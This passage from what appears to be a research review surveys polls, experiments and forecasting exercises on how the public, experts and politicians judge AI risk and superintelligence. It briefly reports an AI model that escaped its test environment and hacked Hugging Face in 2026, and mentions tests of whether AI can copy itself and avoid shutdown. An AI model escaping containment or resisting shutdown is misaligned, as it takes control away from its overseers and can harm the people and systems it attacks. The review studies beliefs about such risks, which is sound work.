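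Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. Because these forecasts assume it has arrived, they come close to measuring whether researchers believe intelligence is powerful. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of its arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Most therefore seem to believe that intelligence is powerful but that its effects could take decades.

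Economists who were told to assume rapid AI progress gave a very different answer, expecting about one extra percentage point of growth. But the questions differed, because the economists were forecasting GDP and their scenario didn't include machines that do every task better than people. On the LEAP panel, where computer scientists and economists answered the same questions, their forecasts were similar.

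Even researchers who take the danger seriously may not put it first. Some AI researchers read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted, and 54 percent of them called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, much as voters who fear extinction rank AI below the cost of living.

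Fifty-five percent of the researchers also said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Field, by contrast, suspects that skeptics don't understand safety research. Both could be partly right, since a person can know a lot about training neural networks and very little about the arguments that they might be dangerous, or the reverse.

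Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047. But the mean chance they gave to extremely bad results fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.

It is harder to say what AI researchers think now. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon". Papers written in 2026, including *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), still use the 2023 figures. Both surveys predate the AI break-ins and mathematical proofs of 2026.

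Experts who agree that AI is risky can still disagree about which risk should come first. In a newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality, at 21.6%.

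### Local officials and members of parliament

Many public officials don't expect AI to become their responsibility, even though they have a duty to prepare for large risks. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials, drew random samples from counties, cities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The researchers caution that officials who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't.

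Across both years, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Just over half said they wouldn't feel adequately informed to make such decisions, and 30% said they would.

One question asked officials whether AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 would be positive or negative. In a year, the share who said negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who said positive fell from 37% to 22%. These changes are too large to be explained by chance. Before answering, a randomly chosen group read that some children born in their community today might be alive in 2100, but this had no clear effect on their answers.

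The officials' expectations for particular effects between 2025 and 2050 changed much less. Across the two years, 83% expected more surveillance, 62% expected more innovation in the United States and 56% expected a higher chance of war between great powers. Such a war could be catastrophic, but the question covered even a small increase in its likelihood. The question about 2100 likewise measures whether officials expect AI to do good or harm, not how much change they expect it to cause.

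Polls of British members of parliament (MPs) are even weaker evidence of their views on long-term risk, because an MP could answer the questions without having thought about superintelligence. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a YouGov poll in which 44% of MPs felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. In another YouGov poll, of just over 100 MPs, 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, as Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?*.

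### What politicians sign and propose

By May 2026, 125 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures had signed a public statement on superintelligence by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against it. They made up about 9% of all members of these bodies, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, whose authors belong to a community that works with ControlAI. Among politicians who met with the group and didn't already support it, about half signed. But politicians who agree to meet may be more open to persuasion than those who don't.

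The statement mentions extinction only to note that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called the risk a priority. A signer can accept that without believing that extinction is likely. But the statement also makes the stronger claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Anyone who sincerely agrees with that believes superintelligence would be powerful and dangerous, even if they doubt that anyone will build it.

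Some people may sign insincerely. Suppose 20 of 100 legislators believe superintelligence would be dangerous, and half of them sign. Of the other 80, one in ten signs to please voters or colleagues. Then 10 of the 18 signers (56%) are believers, as are 10 of the 82 who don't sign (12%). A signature is therefore evidence of belief, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of disbelief, because only a fifth of legislators were believers to begin with.

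Some politicians have gone beyond signing. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI for help with the speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, so supporting one takes little commitment.

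In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. Their summary of the act defines superintelligence as either AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI, or AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. The act would permanently ban both, but only pause other advanced AI development. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

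A law against machines that could overthrow the government makes sense only if such machines are possible, but Sanders and Casar also have other reasons to support the act. In their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they attack "AI oligarchs" as well as uncontrolled machines, and Sanders had already introduced a bill in March to halt data center construction. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) treats the proposal as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much tougher AI policy. A politician who mainly distrusts large technology companies could support every part of the act.

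Politicians who talk about AI mainly as a source of growth are just as hard to interpret. They may think it is ordinary software, or they may expect it to be so powerful that their country must not fall behind. In spring 2023, Rishi Sunak's government published a plan for AI regulation that promised "a pro-innovation approach". Later that year, it held the world's first AI safety summit, which a guest commentary for the British defense institute RUSI cites as a reason for Britain to lead a ban on superintelligence. The plan alone would have given readers little reason to expect the summit.

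## Experiments that try to change people's views of AI risk

It is hard to tell why Sunak's government went from a pro-innovation plan to a safety summit within a year, because so much happened in 2023. Experiments avoid this problem through random assignment. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people, randomly pick 500 to read a warning about AI, and then ask everyone the same questions. The two groups will start out similar in age, politics and worry about AI, so if those who read the warning end up much more worried than the others, the warning is almost certainly the reason.

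Random assignment can show how a message affected the people in an experiment, but it doesn't make them representative of the population, as random selection does in a poll. Several of the experiments below used volunteers from the online panel Prolific, who differ from the population in age and education, so other people might react more or less strongly to the same messages.

### Headlines about extinction

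Critics of AI companies often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments on a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose them afterward to fit the results.

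Some participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing would be consistent across topics.

People who saw the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophes than the control group did. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, as if about one reader in four had raised their rating by one point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points, but this could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

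The experiments showed no consistent sign that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, they raised those ratings by 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than extinction.

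The capability question comes close to measuring whether people believe AI will be powerful, but participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone who gave a higher rating may have come to think AI is more capable or that a catastrophe is more likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem and added separate questions about likelihood. In their second experiment, they also asked participants how powerful they think AI is, but the article doesn't report the answers.

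### Human-like language

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-like descriptions make AI seem more capable than it is, as people who consider "intelligence" a misleading name for software might expect. The study collected 900 responses from Americans on Prolific between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 from people who passed a reading test.

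Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either the language models behind chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. For each subject, one group read a version with human-like wording and another read a plain version. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions before and after reading, and the whole task took 38 minutes on average.

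The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured thirteen outcomes, including whether AI will match human doctors and whether people could lose control of it. With both subjects combined, the evidence favored no effect on twelve outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. They used Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes factors can provide evidence that there is no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot do.

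A fifth group of 97 people read articles about severe risks to society, including one that said AI might soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterward they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their view of AI's effect had changed than if it hadn't, and the same ratio for confidence in safety testing was 37. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the changes. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about losing control of AI had changed.

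The evidence favored no change by a factor of seven on a combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers. The articles therefore made people gloomier about AI without clearly making them expect it to be more capable. However, the combined measure doesn't capture only expected abilities, because it also covers whether people would prefer an AI doctor or teacher.

Hou and colleagues compared this fifth group only with its own earlier answers. Some people may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, so confidence may have fallen partly because the second set made doubtful answers more likely. Comparing the group with the 718 people who read neutral articles would have reduced both problems, since they answered the same questions.

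### Comparing messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages warning about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst.

According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the paper's results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could lower a whole theme's result, as happened to mental health, where a line about an AI therapist did very badly. The exercise also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A person who already worries about work may find a message about jobs compelling and learn nothing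 from it. A message about extinction could rank last and still make some people more afraid.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. It recommends that a case for safety rules start with present problems such as jobs and data centers, continue with the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and only then turn to future catastrophes. The tests had no comparison group, so they can't show whether a real break-in persuades people more than an imagined one.

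*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans that tested messages describing AI's effects on the environment as either positive or negative. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology. However, a person can think AI is good for the environment without believing that it will be powerful.

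None of these experiments shows that an effect lasts. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a chatbot openly arguing against people's political views in a single conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to carry someone in the middle of the range past about 14% of the other participants. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had little effect. The hidden arguments may have been weaker as well as more spread out, but the result still suggests that a large shift within one survey is a poor guide to how much views change in daily life.

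### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the effect of spending longer on the arguments than it takes to read a few headlines. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put questions and counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares wrote the paper together, so the speaker helped measure the talk's effect.

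About 180 people attended. Before and after the event, 89 of them estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table breaks this down by how much people had already heard about the arguments, leaving out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate (%) | Lowered it (%) | Average change (points) |
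| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

The most likely reason newcomers' estimates moved further is that the others had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. Estimates before the event did not differ significantly with familiarity, so a lower starting point does not explain the difference. The fall among self-described experts is based on only two people.

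This is weaker evidence than the randomized experiments. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no control group, such as an audience that heard a skeptic instead. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the measured average shift is too high. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have felt they had known little before.

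Experts may be hard to move for the same reason as the best-informed people at Harvard, but Field's reading test, with about 22 experts per text, was too small to settle this. Answers to Field's statements about risk typically varied by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, so comparing two groups of 22 would give a margin of error of about 0.7 points, more than twice the effect of the extinction headlines. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading would narrow that margin somewhat. Some readers gave reasons for resisting. One objected that the writers "extrapolate naively from a graph", which is a complaint about the evidence rather than a sign of misunderstanding the argument.

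### Months of debate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in various risks, for persuading others as well as for accuracy. By the end, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and the two groups had converged very little, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

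*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller and more intensive debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran next. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and debating with 11 specialists who were worried about AI. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe here means roughly extinction or the collapse of civilization. All figures in the table are medians.

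| Forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

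The skeptics' estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points and the concerned group's fell by five, which still left a gap of almost 20 points. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. But the institute had recruited these people because they disagreed strongly, so they were probably harder to persuade than most.

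The third and fifth rows of the table help show which belief divides the two groups. Both were confident that engineers would build AI this century that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, but the median skeptic expected humans to remain in charge for four centuries longer than the median concerned participant did. Some skeptics doubted how much intelligence can achieve. They argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

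The groups also disagreed about how long AI would take to go from beating people at most mental work to being far better at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. These disagreements are about engineering or danger, so the 405-year difference can't all come from doubt that intelligence is powerful.

These disagreements came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that humans, a more intelligent species, had driven large mammals to extinction on most continents. This is a darker form of Yudkowsky's argument from human dominance. The concerned group also trusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

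This stubbornness also appears outside debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% of their answers described a change of belief, 24% described no change, and 41% described the matter as complicated.

### Who had been right about AI's progress

One commenter on the institute's summary argued that if a long argument can't move people with excellent forecasting records even to 1% or 2%, it probably isn't a good argument. The strength of this objection depends on how well those people forecast AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

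Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Across this outcome and the results on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

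These are only four outcomes, and rapid progress in language models would raise results on all of them at once. The specialists also had no advantage in climate technology, where they overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters did. For example, they expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in both fields expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

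The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk, and superforecasters had badly misjudged AI's progress. These results somewhat weaken the commenter's argument, but they don't support the concerned group's estimates either. Participants in the later debate had said that faster progress in many AI capabilities wouldn't change their minds much about extinction.

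### Wording, argument and evidence

Describing AI in human-like words did little to change people's beliefs in a single sitting, although rewording a poll question can change its result by tens of percentage points. This difference may arise because rewording a question can change what people are judging, while redescribing the same system gives them no new facts. Arguments and alarming stories can raise estimates of the danger among people new to them, at least for an evening, but have much less effect on people who already know them. None of the experiments here shows that a message made people expect superintelligence to change more of the world if it arrived.

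The Forecasting Research Institute found that skeptics of AI risk generally rejected theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. One of the most informative questions that the skeptics and a more concerned group found was whether METR or a similar organization would discover by 2030 that AI can do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would, in expectation, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

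An invented example shows why the figure is so low. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% thinks such a discovery has a 10% chance of happening, and would raise their risk estimate to 0.75% if it happened and lower it to 0.05% if it didn't. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 20% thinks the discovery has a 60% chance, and would move to 24% if it happened and 14% if it didn't. The discovery would make the skeptic's estimate six times as high, but widen the gap between the two from about 20 points to more than 23. The gap would narrow if the discovery didn't happen, because the concerned participant's estimate would fall by many more points than the skeptic's.

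Superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, while AI was improving faster than most had expected. They weren't randomly assigned to see that progress, so something else may have caused the change. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 resembles the demonstrations the skeptics had asked for three years earlier. But if those skeptics reacted like the one in the example, they would still put the chance of catastrophe below 1%, and a poll that offered only "likely" and "unlikely" would record no change.

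## Psychological explanations of the gap

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports on a 2023 survey that asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 31% disagreed. The researchers sorted the reasons these respondents wrote into themes, and one answer could fit several.

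| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36.0 |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4 |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6 |
| People will control AI | 8.8 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8 |
| AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9 |

Only one in twenty gave the reason closest to denying that intelligence is powerful, and several of them were talking about AI as it was in 2023 or about its lack of feelings. The wording may partly explain the most common reason, because the statement put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many respondents rejected that comparison. People also don't always know why they believe something, so psychologists look for causes that people wouldn't report in a survey.

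### Dread and unfamiliarity

*Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarizes the best-known account of how people judge hazards. Slovic and others asked people to rate many hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on a long list of qualities, and found that two factors accounted for most of the differences. One is dread, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and threatens people who didn't choose the risk. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new and poorly understood and its effects may be delayed. People tend to see more risk in hazards that score high on both, as nuclear power did, and the more they dread a hazard, the more strictly they tend to want it regulated.

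AI probably also scores high on both dread and unfamiliarity, so Slovic's model predicts fear of AI and support for regulating it, and polls find that both are common. But neither quality depends on how much a technology can achieve. People can dread AI without expecting it to transform the economy, as they can with radioactive waste.

The polls fit less well with the idea that people fear AI because it is unfamiliar. If experience made AI less frightening, worry should have fallen as millions of people started using chatbots, but it hasn't. However, someone can use a chatbot every day and still feel that nobody knows what AI will do in ten years.

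Researchers studying technologies from nuclear energy to genetically modified food have also found that people who consider a technology useful tend to consider it safe. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this pattern and applies Slovic's approach to AI. One explanation is that people rely on a general feeling about the technology instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. The heavy users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey fit the pattern on medicine and education but not on privacy.

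Clearer Thinking, a group that studies psychology, asked people about 16 AI concerns, including job losses and plagiarism. It found one dominant factor behind the answers, meaning that people who worried more about one concern generally worried more about the rest. A general feeling about AI would produce this result, but so would a habit of choosing high numbers throughout a questionnaire.

### Intelligence as book learning

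Another explanation, from Yudkowsky, is that people mistake intelligence for book learning. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, partly blames films, where clever characters have memorized a lot of science and are bad at romance. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a supposedly brilliant AI tries to destroy humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. When Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o in 2024 whether Ultron could have done better, it promptly listed more effective plans.

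Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If Carlsen makes a move that looks like a blunder, a weaker player checks the board again instead of celebrating. They think people should give a superintelligence this kind of respect in every field.

If they are right, people should expect AI to be good at facts and bad at getting its way. YouGov found that Americans do rate AI higher on factual questions than on creative ones, but they could just be accurately describing the chatbots they have used.

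There is good evidence that people don't equate intelligence with book learning. In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) reviews research from many cultures and finds that people everywhere connect intelligence with success as their own culture defines it. The Chewa people of Zambia count cooperation as a central part of intelligence. In Usenge, a village in Kenya, families value knowledge of herbal medicine and often see little use in Western schooling, so neighbors may think a child who is always reading is not very bright.

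A better explanation is that people think about intelligence within the narrow human range. Curry argues that calling someone smart always means comparing them with other people. Anyone who judges intelligence this way may picture a superintelligence as slightly cleverer than the cleverest person they know, who probably isn't especially powerful. But this remains a conjecture, because neither Curry nor Yudkowsky and Soares tested whether people who think this way expect less from superintelligence. A researcher could test it by explaining the Carlsen example to half the participants in a study, then asking all of them what a mind far beyond any human's could do.

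### Tools that make mistakes

Many people who use AI also see it fail, and may judge what AI could become by those failures. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take down text messages reliably, "so it feels like we're not close to this".

Errors make people rely on AI less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. Each person saw one, three or five failures, with the number chosen at random. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

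This 6-cent drop is small. Someone who relied only on the tool's success rate would value the chance at 45 cents after one failure (0.9 × 50) and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered all the bids. Still, the experiment gives no sign that people overreact to mistakes.

Mistakes on easy tasks might lower people's opinion of an AI's ability more than mistakes on hard ones. An adult who can't count the letters in a word probably can't prove theorems either, but an AI system might be able to. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes two earlier studies of this problem. Vafa and colleagues found that people can use a person's performance on one task to predict their performance on another, but do this poorly for language models. Dreyfuss and Raux found that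 people expect a language model to have trouble with whatever humans find hard. Yet in the diagram experiment, failures on the simplest diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on the most complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

People may also generalize too much from AI's successes. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people overestimated AI's performance relative to their own, and expected its ability in one area to predict its ability in others even after seeing evidence that it didn't. Someone who reasons this way will trust AI's judgment less after seeing it misspell a word and more after seeing it prove a theorem.

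Heavy users rate AI's thinking more highly, which is further evidence against this explanation, though people who find AI stupid have less reason to use it. None of these experiments measured views of future systems, so they don't show whether the mistakes AI makes today lower people's expectations of superintelligence.

### Very large and distant harms

Scope neglect is the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the size of a harm. For example, people may offer about as much money to save 200,000 birds as to save 2,000. If they treat human deaths similarly, a risk to eight billion people might feel only slightly more urgent than a risk to a city.

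Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version of this puzzle, chose the second difference because only extinction ends the human future. The table gives the percentage who agreed with Parfit, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

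| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 |
| It kills zebras | 44 | 35 |
| It makes people sterile | 47 | 29 |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50 | 39 |
| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would have a long and wonderful future | 77 | 67 |

Among 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% agreed with Parfit without any reminder.

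Most members of the public disagreed with Parfit, but their answer is arithmetically correct if only deaths count, because the first difference is then four times as large as the second. The effect of the reminders suggests that many had not thought about future generations. Someone who has thought about them and still gives priority to people alive now holds a moral view rather than a bias.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting scope neglect would change people's priorities, in studies that covered extinction from any cause. In 2022, the median American respondent put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's top priority.

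In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Thinking about the city lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when these people chose between spending on extinction risks and on issues such as health care and homelessness, they answered almost the same as the other half. In another experiment, people learned to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. This changed neither their thresholds nor their priorities, though it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

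Scope neglect therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low priority. Helplessness doesn't seem to be either, since 92% of the 2022 respondents thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their data give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (current issues first) to +3 (extinction first), people who received no special instruction averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later.

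Psychological distance is a related explanation. According to construal-level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away, unlikely or happening to strangers, and an abstract danger may not feel urgent. *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on 11,775 people. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and low likelihood had an effect of 0.03. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 earlier findings failed to replicate. Defenders of the theory object that many participants in the 2026 study weren't paying attention.

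People might still respond more strongly to a danger that feels close, even if distance doesn't make their thinking more abstract. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to imagine a long-term risk as a personal experience. Compared with reading an expert's description, this shifted attitudes to satellite cybersecurity policy by 0.54 standard deviations, but attitudes to science funding by only 0.16. The experiments didn't cover risks from AI.

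Scope neglect and psychological distance could at most explain why people who accept that AI is dangerous don't make it their top concern. They don't explain why someone would expect superintelligence to change little.

### Distrust of AI companies

In September 2026, 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. When the head of an AI company warns that AI could take over the internet, the warning also implies that the company makes something extraordinarily powerful, so someone who distrusts the speaker may take it as advertising.

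Of the same respondents, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% were both concerned and distrustful. This suggests that distrust doesn't generally lead people to dismiss the danger. It may even add to their fear, because a dangerous technology is worse in the hands of people they don't trust.

Distrust is a more plausible reason for doubting AI's power, since people can dismiss boasts about AI and still fear it. Quinnipiac's published results don't show whether people took the warnings as marketing. An experiment could give randomly assigned groups the same warning, attributed to a chief executive, a former employee or a university scientist, then ask separately how powerful and how dangerous they expect AI to be.

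### The assumption that someone will keep control

Trust that engineers or governments will keep AI under control could explain a lack of fear, but not a lack of belief in power.

Few people give human control of AI as their reason. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 8.8% of those who disagreed with the statement did, or about 3% of the whole sample. Some wrote that AI does only what people program it to do, and one didn't see why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". Others may have found this too obvious to mention. But a majority in the Yahoo/YouGov poll thought humans were likely to lose control of AI, so most Americans don't seem to take control for granted. The assumption was more common among the AI experts Field surveyed, about a third of whom thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI.

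Rethink Priorities left open whether correcting misunderstandings about control would change anyone's mind. It conducted its survey three years before the AI break-ins of 2026.

### Careers and short horizons

Executives have practical reasons to think about next year instead of the distant future. Investors watch quarterly profits, bonuses often depend on recent results, and many executives will have retired by 2040. A chief executive may lose the job for spending heavily to prepare for superintelligence and being wrong, but probably not for being taken by surprise along with every competitor.

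Such incentives can also affect beliefs through motivated reasoning, which means judging an argument by whether one likes its conclusion. Someone who has spent thirty years learning the insurance business may not want to believe that a machine could make that knowledge worthless.

If these incentives were the main cause, people without them should expect more from AI. But American workers expected a smaller productivity gain at their companies than executives did. Workers may have motives of their own, such as fear for their jobs, so it would be better to compare hired managers with owners who plan to leave the company to their children. Both groups would need to be asked about 2040 instead of the next three years.

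### Whether the doubt needs explaining

All these explanations assume that doubt about AI's power is a mistake. If the skeptics are right that institutions and bottlenecks will limit AI's effects, people who expect modest change may be correct.

People can also have substantive reasons to doubt that intelligence brings power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many different fields, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power depended on a party, a police force and an army, and a person can reasonably ask how an intelligent machine would get the equivalent.

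Showing that a belief comes from bias requires showing that it responds to things irrelevant to its truth. For example, if people expected less from superintelligence after watching *Age of Ultron*, that would be evidence of bias. The belief could still be correct, because people sometimes reach true conclusions for bad reasons.

People who believe in AI's power can be biased too. Many who build AI will become rich if it is powerful. Scientists and programmers owe much of their success to being clever, which may lead them to overestimate what cleverness can do. Believers also tend to gather with people who agree with them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that 93% of the attendees surveyed at Soares's Harvard talk already agreed before it began that reducing AI's existential risk should be a global priority, while 59% of Americans had agreed with a similar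 statement in an earlier Rethink Priorities poll. If AI proves the Riemann hypothesis, people who expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others may conclude too quickly that AI will soon be just as good at politics.

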